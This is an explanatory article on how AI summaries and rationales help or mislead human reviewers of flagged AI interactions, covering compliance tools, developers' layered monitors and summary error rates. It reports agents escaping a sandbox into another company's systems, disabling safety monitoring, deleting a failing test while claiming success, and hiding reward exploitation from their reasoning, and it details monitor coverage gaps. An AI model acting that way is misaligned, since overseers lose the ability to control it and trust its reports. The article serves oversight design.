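# Explaining flagged AI interactions to compliance reviewers: summaries, reasons and the risk of over-trust

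## How flagged AI interactions reach a human reviewer

Companies that sell AI systems, and companies whose staff use them, run software to check conversations with those systems for breaches of rules. When the software finds something suspicious, it flags the interaction or account as a possible breach. In many cases, a human reviewer then has to decide whether it is a breach and, if so, what happens next.

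A reviewer could work from the interaction history, the full record of prompts, answers, tool calls, files and times. For a single question to a chatbot, the history fits on a screen. For a customer with months of conversations, or for an AI agent (a system that works through a task by itself, running commands and editing files), it can be longer than anyone has time to read. A second AI system may therefore summarize the record, and the reviewer may also get a rationale (a stated reason for the flag). Someone's job or account can then depend on these two short, machine-written texts, so it matters whether they are accurate and help the reviewer.

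Firms do this kind of review to supervise their staff, whose emails, chats and prompts to AI assistants may break securities law or the firm's own code of conduct. AI developers do it to look for misuse by customers and misconduct by agents.

### What happened, why the system flagged it, and whether it breaks a rule

Suppose a trader at a bank asks an AI assistant to draft a message telling a client to delay an order until the bank's own desk has finished buying. Software flags the request as possible stock manipulation. The reviewer then has to answer three questions that are easy to confuse.

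A summary describes what happened, such as what the trader typed, what the assistant wrote back and whether anyone sent the draft. It is accurate if it states nothing false about the record, and complete if it includes everything that could change the decision. Suppose a colleague had asked the trader, a few messages earlier, for an example to use in a training course on market abuse. A summary that omits this request would be incomplete even if everything in it were accurate.

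The system may have flagged the request because a classifier reacted to the words about finishing buying, or because the client's name is on a watch list. A rationale is faithful if it names the actual cause of the flag, and plausible if it sounds convincing to a reader. A rationale can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a language model given the request and the label "stock manipulation" can write a convincing paragraph about harm to the client even if the name on the watch list caused the flag. An evidence span, a passage quoted word for word from the record, lets the reviewer confirm that the trader wrote the words, but it does not show that those words caused the flag.

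The reviewer decides whether the request breaks a rule, which often requires facts from outside both texts, such as what the bank allows in training material. An error in the rationale is evidence about the software and does not show that the trader is innocent. A rationale can also be entirely faithful, for example in stating that the classifier's score was above its threshold, without the trader being guilty.

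### A message inside a firm

Firms use Microsoft Purview Communication Compliance to search their staff's email, Teams chats and conversations with AI assistants. An administrator writes a policy, a set of conditions based on keywords, types of sensitive information, or classifiers (machine-learning models that recognise a category such as threats or stock manipulation). A message that meets the conditions becomes a policy match and joins a queue of pending items. Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts* distinguishes a match from an alert. The software creates an alert and emails a designated recipient once a set number of matches has built up.

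If the trader typed the request into Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, the request can become a match like any email. Microsoft explains in its guide to AI interactions that Copilot's answer gets its own entry, but only if it also meets a condition. The queue can therefore contain only one side of an exchange. A timeline of the user's activity gives the details of both sides, but the reviewer has to open it.

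When a reviewer opens a match, a yellow banner shows the condition that caused it but does not explain which part of the text triggered the classifier. A plain-text view highlights relevant terms, but only in English. The banner covers only Microsoft's own trainable classifiers and the sensitive information types, so a match on the bank's own keyword list does not appear in it. Sometimes the visible message contains nothing that fits the policy. The matching words may instead be in a link's URL, an image description, an encoded string or an attachment's name. In such cases, Microsoft advises reviewers to download the message, open the raw file in a text editor and search for the policy's keywords one at a time. A reviewer who never opens the raw file might well dismiss the match as a glitch.

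If the trader pasted the finished draft into a Teams chat, the reviewer can select "Summarize" to get an AI summary of that message. A version of Copilot built into Purview condenses the message together with any attachments, recordings or meeting transcripts. The message must have at least 100 words and fewer than 15,000. Microsoft lists Teams, email and Viva Engage (Microsoft's workplace social network) messages as eligible, but not prompts to AI assistants.

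Two features of this summary affect whether a reviewer should rely on it. Copilot does not include the surrounding conversation when it summarises a Teams message, so the colleague's request for a training example would be missing. The reviewer would find it in a separate view that shows up to five messages on either side of the match, and up to twenty on request. The suggested prompt also names the suspected category. For a message flagged by the stock-manipulation classifier, the reviewer can ask for a summary "in the context of" stock manipulation. This makes sense for a long attachment with one relevant page, but it directs the summary towards whatever looks like manipulation.

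Microsoft's product overview states that the software takes no automatic action without an investigator's review, and that a person must view a message before anyone acts on it. The software also replaces the names of senders and recipients with pseudonyms to reduce bias. The viewing requirement is fairly weak, since a reviewer can open a message, read the summary beside it and act on the summary alone. By default, when a reviewer resolves a match, the software also closes it under every other policy that caught it, including policies outside that reviewer's remit, so a hasty decision may have wider effects than the reviewer intends. A reviewer can reopen a resolved message, but somebody has to notice the mistake first.

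In related Purview tools, which guard against data loss and risky insiders, AI is now used a step earlier in the process. A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2025) describes an agent that ranks alerts by risk and explains each ranking. The explanation influences which cases a person looks at first, before it influences any verdict.

### A customer's account at an AI developer

An AI developer faces much larger numbers and knows less about the people it is judging. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how cases of suspected violence reach a reviewer. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave, using tools such as classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and software that matches files against known material. Trained staff then assess a flagged account or conversation by looking at the exchange itself, the surrounding conversation and patterns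 over time. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance.

It is less clear how many flags get this treatment. According to that description, trained personnel assess an account or conversation once the system flags it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated a week later, says only that the company's team "may review" flagged content. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) states that some interventions happen without waiting for human review. Its classifiers, which are versions of Claude, can add instructions to a live conversation to steer the answer and, in a narrow set of cases, can stop the answer altogether. Anthropic bases measures against an account, from warnings to termination, on an investigation of patterns of violations.

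Some of those patterns show only across many conversations. To monitor for problems such as harmful cyber use, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account. An interaction summary describes one exchange between a user and an AI system, and a usage summary describes many exchanges, based on their interaction summaries. Anyone who reads only the usage summary is reading a summary of summaries of what the customer typed.

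Such methods are appealing because of the volumes involved. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or roughly 63,000 a day. It seems very unlikely that people read the history behind each one. The total covers breaches of any Anthropic policy, including the one on which regions it serves, so it doesn't show how often a flag for dangerous use is right.

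Reviewers in both settings have much the same options. They can dismiss the flag, ask for more information, warn the user, restrict what the user can do, or escalate the case to people with more authority or expertise.

| Decision | In a firm that uses Purview | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | Resolve the match, if need be as misclassified | Dismiss the flag or lower its priority |
| Ask for more | Load the surrounding chat, tag the message "Questionable", ask another reviewer to look | Send the case for more detailed human review |
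| Warn | Send the user a notice from a template | Tell the user of the possible violation and its consequences |
| Restrict | Remove the message from Teams | Block sharing, limit access or close the account |
| Escalate | Open a case for legal discovery | Investigate in depth and, for some cases, notify the police |

Users can appeal against OpenAI's decisions, and the company reverses those it finds mistaken. Appeals can correct wrongful bans, but they don't catch dangerous accounts that a reviewer cleared, because the users of those accounts have no reason to appeal.

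A single record can also fall under more than one rule, so a reviewer needs to know which rule is being applied before deciding whether there was a breach. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged a Canadian user's account for the "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the police, but decided against it, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*, which relays the Associated Press. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports, and the company defended its caution by saying that unannounced police visits to someone's home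 can cause distress. The same conversations therefore breached the usage policy but, in the company's judgement, did not meet the standard for calling the police. Neither outlet reports what the reviewers had in front of them, so the decision can't be attributed to a summary.

By April 2026 OpenAI was describing its referral criteria as flexible, because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. The company claims to have made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). This second-hand account notes that the figure has no breakdown.

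### An agent's session

Developers also review their own agents. OpenAI uses a language model to monitor the coding agents that its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports the figures that the company disclosed in March 2026. The monitor examines each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts staff to suspicious sessions. In five months it covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's work on a task. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety-oversight and security-incident teams. No real conversation reached the highest severity level in that period.

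A thousand alerts in five months is six or seven a day, which a small team can read carefully. The monitor does nearly all the sorting before a person is involved, and fewer than one trajectory in ten thousand produces a moderate alert.

Many of the 1,000 came from tests in which OpenAI staff had tried to provoke bad conduct. These cases show why the three questions need separate answers. The agent may have done what the alert describes, and the monitor may have flagged it for the right reason, but the reviewer should not treat it as a security incident, because a colleague staged it. If the alert includes the fact that it was a test, the reviewer can close in seconds a case that might otherwise take an hour.

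### Why most flags can be false alarms

Breaches are usually rare, and it is easy to underestimate how much this affects the reviewer's queue. Suppose 500 out of 1,000,000 interactions are breaches, and the flagging system has error rates that sound respectable. It flags 90% of the real breaches (its recall) and 0.5% of the innocent interactions (its false-alarm rate).

The system flags 0.9 × 500 = 450 of the breaches and misses 50. It also flags 0.005 × 999,500, or about 4,998, of the innocent interactions, so the reviewers receive about 5,448 flags. Precision, the share of flags that are real breaches, is 450 / 5,448, or about 8%, which means about eleven false alarms for every real breach.

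In general, if *p* is the share of interactions that are breaches, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When breaches are rare, precision depends mainly on how *f* compares with *p*. In the example, the false-alarm rate is ten times the rate of breaches. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, whereas a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would raise it to 47%. Microsoft names the false-positive rate and recall, measured on test data, as two of the most important metrics for its classifiers. Both are reasonable metrics, but neither is precision. Precision measured on a test set can also be badly misleading. If half the messages in the test set were breaches, this system would show a precision of 99%.

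Reviewers then add their own errors. Suppose they confirm 95% of the real breaches that reach them and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms. They will uphold about 428 real breaches and 250 innocent interactions, so more than a third of the cases they confirm are mistakes. Explanations that helped them recognise every real breach would catch another 22 or so, while explanations that cut wrongful confirmations from 5% to 1% would spare about 200 innocent interactions. We can't decide where to focus effort from these counts alone, because a missed breach may do far more harm than a wrongful warning, as Tumbler Ridge suggests. Still, explanations have to help reviewers clear cases as well as confirm them.

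A rationale that gives only reasons for the flag can make false alarms look like breaches. This can encourage over-reliance, which is following the system when it is wrong. General scepticism leads to under-reliance, which is rejecting the system when it is right. A reviewer who dismissed all 5,448 flags unread would be correct 92% of the time but would let through all 450 breaches. The reviewer of the trader's message needs information that would distinguish a breach from a false alarm, including the colleague's request for a training example, whether the draft ever went to a client, and which condition the message matched.

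## Summarising a long interaction history

In the trader's case, a reviewer can find the colleague's request for a training example by scrolling up a few messages. In a record of several hundred conversations, or of a week of an agent's work, the fact that separates a breach from a false alarm could be anywhere, and sometimes no single message contains it. Developers mainly handle records this long by having a model condense the whole record in stages or by having an AI agent search it and report back.

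### Harm that no single exchange shows

In much automated monitoring, a classifier scores each prompt or answer separately, and the developer counts how many of a user's interactions score above a threshold. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains why this wasn't enough for a feature that Anthropic launched in October 2024, which lets Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing an interface or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

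Suppose a click farm makes 3,000 such requests and the classifier gives each one a 1% chance of being harmful. None comes near a threshold of 50%, so the click farm's violation rate is zero. Adding up the scores gives an alarming total of 30, but a software tester who made 3,000 similar requests would get the same total. Lowering the threshold to 1% flags them both. If two users have the same list of scores, no rule that uses only the scores can tell them apart.

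A single request to click a button is ambiguous, so a better classifier would not solve this problem. The pattern across requests distinguishes the tester, who works through the pages of one product, from the click farm, which works through adverts on hundreds of unrelated sites. Turning each request into a number loses that pattern.

Classifiers also tend to miss harms that nobody listed in advance, since developers train them on specific categories. Staff could look for new kinds of misuse by reading unflagged traffic, but Sumers and colleagues consider this impractical at Anthropic's scale and a potential threat to users' privacy.

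Agents raise a similar problem within a single task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that a model that works for a long time has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of such a model, the company saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had not caught. It paused access and added monitoring of the whole trajectory before restoring access.

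### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

Anthropic published a method called hierarchical summarisation in February 2025. It keeps a short summary of each exchange instead of only a number, and runs alongside the classifiers.

In the first stage, a language model reads everything that went into and came out of Claude in one exchange. This can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of mixed text and screenshots (a token is the unit of text a language model processes, roughly three-quarters of an English word). The model then writes an interaction summary of a few hundred tokens with a fixed structure, covering what the user wanted, any real-world outcome, and metadata such as the languages used. For the click farm, a summary might record that the user asked Claude to click a banner on a recipe site and that Claude clicked it.

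The second stage puts hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, into a single context window (the text a model can process at once). The model then writes a usage summary that breaks the activity down by type and analyses the potential harms. From 400 summaries, for example, the model can detect that a user has clicked banners on 300 sites and never reported a bug.

Staff can't tell from a usage summary alone which of many thousands of users to look at first, so Anthropic also puts definitions of several tiers of harm in the prompt, with examples of behaviour for each. The model writes the summary and assigns a tier, which staff use to decide what to review. The same procedure also works on a single exchange, where it acts as an ordinary classifier.

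The prompt also includes an instruction to flag overtly harmful use that the list doesn't cover. In one case the system flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which Anthropic had not described in the prompt. This is an advantage over a classifier with fixed categories. The instruction probably also causes some false alarms, because "overtly harmful" leaves a lot to the model's judgement. Sumers and colleagues publish no precision or recall for the tiers.

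Finally, the model cites representative exchanges to support its usage summary, so a reviewer can open a few and check whether they fit the description. Anthropic applies the same access controls to the summaries as to the conversations. Its separate system, Clio, summarises and clusters interactions to find patterns across many users, whereas hierarchical summarisation examines individual users in depth and flags potential harm.

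Summarising a long interaction history compresses it drastically. The following budget uses invented but realistic sizes for one heavy user. It assumes that the whole record is text and that the reviewer reads 250 words a minute.

| What the reviewer reads | Tokens | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 exchanges of 50,000 tokens each | 20,000,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 400 interaction summaries of 300 tokens each | 120,000 | 6 hours |
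| One usage summary | 800 | 2 to 3 minutes |

The first stage shrinks the record by a factor of about 167 and the second by a factor of 150, for a combined factor of 25,000. This saves the reviewer time, but a model still has to read all 20 million tokens once for every user the developer monitors this way, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong.

The second stage can't recover details that the first stage leaves out. This matters most for the harms that the method is supposed to catch, because the model summarises each exchange without access to the other 399. An advertiser's account number in the corner of a screenshot seems irrelevant in one exchange, but it could connect 300 of them. The fixed structure lets a developer request such details in every summary, but only if the developer knows in advance that they matter.

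Citations let a reviewer check what the usage summary claims, but they don't lead to exchanges that the model overlooked. In Anthropic's own ratings, more than 95% of interaction summaries were accurate and complete enough for judging harm. Its reviewers read the cited exchanges and some others chosen at random.

Apart from activity by people Anthropic knew were testing its defences, the worst misuse the method had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This is mildly reassuring about how people used the feature in its first months, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform against rarer and more serious misuse.

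### OpenAI's investigating agent

A summariser selects what to keep before anyone has asked a question about the record, whereas an investigating agent starts with a suspicion and searches the original record for anything relevant to it.

OpenAI uses such agents to watch its own models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system of numbered layers that runs from quick screening to a human response. The company uses "misalignment" to mean conduct that departs from what it expects of a model, such as deceiving people, acting without authorisation or manipulating an evaluation. NDTV Profit and the Spanish-language Diario TI's *OpenAI* describe the layers in detail.

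Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns while it runs. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. It also passes a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag to the next layer. Training runs in which the most advanced models learn by trial and reward skip the probes and go straight to that layer, as does internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

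At layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. For work that skips the probes, this review happens at the end of each turn. It also happens whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room in its context window.

If the reviewer model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent takes over at layer 2. It can look up the purpose of an evaluation, which matters because a security test may have asked for an attack on a server, as with the alerts that OpenAI's staff had provoked on purpose. It can also read the available transcripts from all of the flagged agent's context windows, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. A program can count exactly how often an agent contacted a particular address, whereas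 a model that has read a long transcript may only be able to estimate it.

OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox (the closed environment it is supposed to work in). The alignment investigator looks for conduct worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

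Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including evaluations and training runs. It compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, system telemetry (automatic measurements of machine activity) and information from earlier incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

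For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it monitors every training run of this kind, every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools. But according to Diario TI, only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake someone at any hour. Other traffic produces alerts during working hours, and OpenAI has switched alerts off for internal Codex use. The company says false alarms prevent it from keeping alerts on around the clock everywhere, so even a multi-stage investigation evidently leaves more false alarms than its staff can handle.

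The best public evidence for the system comes from two incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on those evaluations. When it later replayed the recorded behaviour through the new system, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on a case it already knew well, and nobody has published an independent check.

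The other incident was live: in September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Both cases suggest that the system can be fast, but they don't show how often it misses something, and OpenAI's post gives no detection rates. The post reports that monitors built on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors built on two related models, though the company had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol.

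### Cost, coverage and what gets lost

Investigation is expensive, so cheaper layers choose the cases. Suppose the probes screen 1,000,000 sessions and flag 2% of them. The reviewer model receives those 20,000 plus a random 5% of the other 980,000 (49,000). If it finds 1% of these 69,000 sessions suspicious, the investigator handles 690 cases. At an assumed $5 per investigation, this costs $3,450, compared with $5 million for investigating every session.

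The drawback of this saving is that misses accumulate across the layers. If the probes catch 90% of real incidents, the random sample raises the share that reaches the reviewer model only to 90.5%. If the reviewer model and the investigator each catch 90% of the incidents they receive, about 73% of all real incidents reach a person, assuming the layers' mistakes are independent.

The random sample is more useful as a measurement. Ten real incidents among the 49,000 sampled sessions would imply about 200 among all the sessions that the probes had let through. Diario TI reports that OpenAI takes the sample because the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

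Sampling rates differ a good deal between companies and kinds of traffic. Anthropic reviews transcripts of its internal AI use after the fact, and for part of that traffic it reviews only 0.2%, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). At that rate, an incident confined to one transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of being reviewed.

Hierarchical summarisation has better coverage when a developer applies it to all users, because a model then reads every exchange, even if nothing looked suspicious. The table compares the two methods on the assumption that it is applied this way.

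| | Hierarchical summarisation | Investigating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Grows with all traffic | Grows with the number and depth of investigations |
| Coverage | Every exchange, once, in condensed form | Only cases that an earlier layer selects, but in the original |
| Best suited to | Patterns over many harmless-looking exchanges | Reconstructing what happened in a suspicious case |
| Likely losses | Details that seemed irrelevant within one exchange | Whole cases that no earlier layer flagged, and evidence that the agent never searched for |

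An investigating agent might miss the click farm. It could establish the pattern quickly once it had the case, but no single click would raise the suspicion needed to start an investigation. OpenAI's system partly addresses this at layer 3, where alignment reviewers compare reports from different investigations to find recurring patterns. This resembles the second stage of Anthropic's method, except that it covers only cases that were already suspicious.

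The investigator's report is also a summary, written by a model that selected what to examine. If the model started from the hypothesis that an agent was stealing data, it may have read the network logs closely and skimmed everything else.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what it can cost to investigate a very large record. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had set up without permission. The investigators delegated much of the reading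 to AI agents and spent roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI had to raise their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

Such spending is plausible for one major incident but not for a daily queue. Even with it, the findings were not certain. METR acknowledged that the agents it relied on were often unreliable, and Hall and Thompson ask how the team could know that those agents were telling the truth about the agents under investigation.

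A developer can also lack part of the interaction history. One version of OpenAI's monitoring system covers some customers' use of its most capable models. OpenAI honours agreements not to retain these customers' data, which can limit the context available to the monitors. This version does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

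### A test on computer-using agents

Few studies compare these methods directly. The most relevant public test of hierarchical summarisation outside Anthropic comes from *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, CUAHarm, has 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, deleting system logs or altering the revenue figures in a company document. The agents had up to 15 steps in a sandbox, and a program checked the machine's final state to see whether they had succeeded.

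Nine language models acted as the agents. Most attempted many of the tasks, with success rates from 42% for GPT-5 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o and three generations of Claude Sonnet then served as monitors. A monitor judged the run at each step, and a single judgement of "malicious" counted as a detection. In the main condition, the monitor saw the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning and actions.

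The monitors detected an average of 77% of the 52 harmful tasks, missing about 12. They detected an average of about 94% of a separate set of 52 ordinary malicious prompts, such as a request for fake news. Tian and colleagues suggest that a single, self-contained answer is easier to interpret than a series of small actions.

Context accounted for part of the performance, since most monitors did worse when they saw only the commands. In one example, the user had told the agent to move image files stealthily so that someone could later take them out without authorisation. A monitor that saw only a command copying pictures to another folder reasonably rated the task harmless. The click-farm case involves the same problem on a larger scale than this one short task.

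Tian and colleagues call the 77% accuracy, but it is recall. They tested the monitors only on malicious tasks, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. This also makes it hard to say which monitor was best. GPT-4o detected 81% and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet 76%, but GPT-4o may also flag more harmless tasks. The researchers did create harmless versions of the tasks, but they used them to find out why an agent had refused, not to test the monitors.

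Hierarchical summarisation improved detection by up to 13%, and the newer of the two monitors that used it gained more. If that means percentage points, the gain is about seven of the 52 tasks. Tian and colleagues tried the method on only one agent, Claude 4 Sonnet, which attempted each task once. With so few tasks, a result near 77% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the improvement is encouraging but far from certain.

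The benchmark also differs from Anthropic's use of the method. Each task was harmful from the first instruction, and most runs ended within ten steps, whereas Anthropic designed the method to find patterns over hundreds of exchanges. The gain suggests that a monitor benefits from considering the steps together, but it doesn't show that a usage summary would reveal a click farm.

A later study gives a rough idea of how many false alarms this kind of monitoring can raise. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* relays the study, in which AI models read agents' logs to look for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a test to get a high score without doing the task). The models caught about 98% of it but raised roughly 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only about 40% of their flags were correct. This account is second-hand, and reward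 hacking differs from the misuse in CUAHarm, so the rise from 77% to 98% doesn't measure progress.

### The agent's own account of its work

An agent usually ends a task with a short, readable report of what it did. A developer could pass that report to the reviewer as the summary, which seems easier than producing a separate one because the report already exists.

The problem is that the agent under review writes the report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%, or about 170 sessions. In one of them, an agent updating a set of software tests removed a failing test, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests had been converted, with a green tick beside the claim. A reviewer who read only the final report would have no reason to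 doubt it.

Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI agent falsely told its user that it had not done something. The problem persists in newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to OpenAI's own documentation, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

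The 2% rate is an average over ordinary sessions, but reviewers see flagged ones. An agent that has broken a rule has more to leave out of its report than one that has fixed a bug, so the report is likely to be least reliable in flagged sessions, where reviewers most need it.

An agent's self-reports can also enter a record less obviously. When its context window fills up, the agent condenses its earlier work and continues from the condensed version. An investigator who opens only the latest window relies on the agent's account of everything before it, so OpenAI's investigator has good reason to read the transcripts from earlier windows too. Similarly, if an interaction summary lists "tests converted" as an outcome, that may come from the agent's closing message. The summary would be safer if it separated what the agent claimed from what the commands and their results establish.

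An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, as the deleted test shows, but the agent writes that too. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting rewards while keeping this out of their written reasoning. A model penalised in training whenever its reasoning revealed misconduct might learn to conceal the misconduct instead of stopping it. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI therefore keeps a sample in training, with its reward unchanged, when it triggers a misalignment monitor.

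Records produced by other systems, such as network logs and the state of the files afterwards, don't depend on the agent's description. But they don't show why the agent acted, and they may be incomplete, so the agent's account is still worth keeping as a set of claims to check. If the agent reported that it had converted every test and the file history shows that it deleted one, the reviewer learns both that a test is missing and that the agent's report was false.

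## Checking a summary for false statements and omissions

Reviewers can treat any summary as a set of claims to check against the record, just as they should treat an agent's report on its own work. The errors that matter in compliance change what a user appears to have done, or leave out the circumstances that made the user's actions acceptable. Many other errors, such as a misspelt file name, are harmless.

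### An invented case of pasted client records

The following case is invented. A pension company forbids its staff to put clients' personal data into its AI assistant. Software flags an employee for pasting client records, and the reviewer receives 60 exchanges with this summary:

> The employee pasted 40 rows of names, addresses and account numbers into the assistant. She suggested uploading the full client list and said she was allowed to use live data. She asked how to check whether a file had gone out, then uploaded the live client file. She emailed the output to a personal address. She was collecting client data for her own use.

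This summary makes her look guilty of data theft. To check it, the reviewer splits it into claims that can each be true or false on their own, and looks for each one in the record. A claim is supported if the record confirms it, contradicted if the record conflicts with it, and absent if the record neither confirms it nor rules it out.

| Claim | What the record contains | Mark | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
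| She pasted 40 rows of names, addresses and account numbers | The rows are in exchange 7 | Supported | None |
| She suggested uploading the full client list | The assistant suggested it in exchange 22 | Contradicted | Wrong speaker |
| She said she was allowed to use live data | In exchange 23 she wrote that she was not allowed to | Contradicted | Lost negation |
| She asked how to check whether a file had gone out, then uploaded one | She asked in exchange 42, after the attempt in exchange 41 | Contradicted | Wrong order of events |
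| She uploaded the live client file | The firm's software blocked the upload | Contradicted | Attempt reported as a completed act |
| She emailed the output to a personal address | No exchange mentions an email | Absent | Invented fact |
| She was collecting client data for her own use | No exchange gives this purpose | Absent | Guess at intent stated as fact |

The order of events matters because her question suggests planning if she asked it before the upload and worry if she asked it after.

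Only the first claim survives, and it may be the most misleading of all. In exchange 3 the employee had pasted a note from her manager, telling her to build a letter template from a training file whose clients don't exist. In exchange 58 she asked for help reporting the blocked upload to the compliance team. The summary omits both facts, and a reviewer who went through it claim by claim would not find out, because no claim refers to them. A corrected version could read:

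> The employee pasted 40 rows of names, addresses and account numbers (exchange 7). She had earlier pasted a note, which she attributed to her manager, telling her to use a training file of invented clients (3). The assistant suggested uploading the full client list (22), and she replied that she was not allowed to use live data (23). She later tried to attach a file with the same name as the live client list, and the firm's software blocked it (41). She said she had picked the wrong file and asked how to check that nothing had gone out (42). She then asked for help reporting the incident to compliance (58). It is not established whether the 40 rows match the training file, why she selected the live file, or whether she sent the report.

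Even in this version, she may have broken the rule, since trying to attach the live file may itself be a violation. But the reviewer now knows to compare the 40 rows with the training file and ask the compliance team whether a report arrived.

### How common these errors are

For *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every error in 192 summaries of short conversations between people and an AI assistant. About 70% of the summaries contained at least one invented or distorted statement, and 30% skipped at least one turn of the conversation entirely. The rates for a system in use today are probably lower, because the annotators applied a strict standard and the summaries came from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model well behind current ones.

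21% of the summaries presented a speaker's claim as fact. This often happened in the opening sentences, because people tend to start by explaining why they are asking. The error is easy to overlook in compliance work. A user who wants help breaking into a server may well begin by claiming to be a security tester. If the summary states this as fact, the reviewer may dismiss the flag because of a false claim. For the same reason, the corrected summary above reports that the employee "said" she had picked the wrong file.

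Newer models seem to make fewer mistakes. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that answer questions about meetings. Their software learned which kinds of question caused failures and asked more of them. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 15% of its answers, GPT-4.1 in 10% and GPT-5.2-chat in 5%. These rates overstate how often the assistants fail in ordinary use, because the software was looking for hard questions. More than 60% of the failures were overconfident paraphrases, unjustified numbers or statements attributed to the wrong speaker.

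Direct contradictions of the record appear to be rare. In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026), an automated evaluator judged about 9,700 claims inaccurate. It classified more than 8,800 of them as unsupported or fabricated, 131 as changes in certainty and 114 as contradictions. It also counted 2,200 missing points. Most of the unsupported claims came from summaries of White House events, so the proportions may differ for workplace chats.

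Guesses at intent are harder to count, because many of them are reasonable. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) uses "circumstantial inference" for details that the summariser infers from circumstantial evidence but the speakers never state. These inferences can be useful in a summary of a family's chat, but in a compliance case the reviewer often has to decide the user's intent, so the summariser should supply the evidence and leave the inference to the reviewer.

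When the user is an agent, a summary can also misstate what the agent had permission to do. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines the notes agents write to summarize their earlier work. In one example, an agent's summary misreported a single rejection as a standing requirement for approval. The agent that continued from this summary asked for confirmation in all four runs, but in none after the researchers rewrote the relevant sentences to state that no approval was necessary. A reviewer who relied on the same notes could mistake an earlier, permitted action for a breach.

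### Where errors occur in long records

Models tend to neglect the middle of what they summarise. Most of the skipped turns in Ramnath and colleagues' dialogues were in the middle, even though the longest dialogue had only 20 turns. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found the same pattern in much longer documents. Without extra training, every model it tested drew less evidence from the middle, although the material that belonged in the summaries was spread evenly in all but one dataset.

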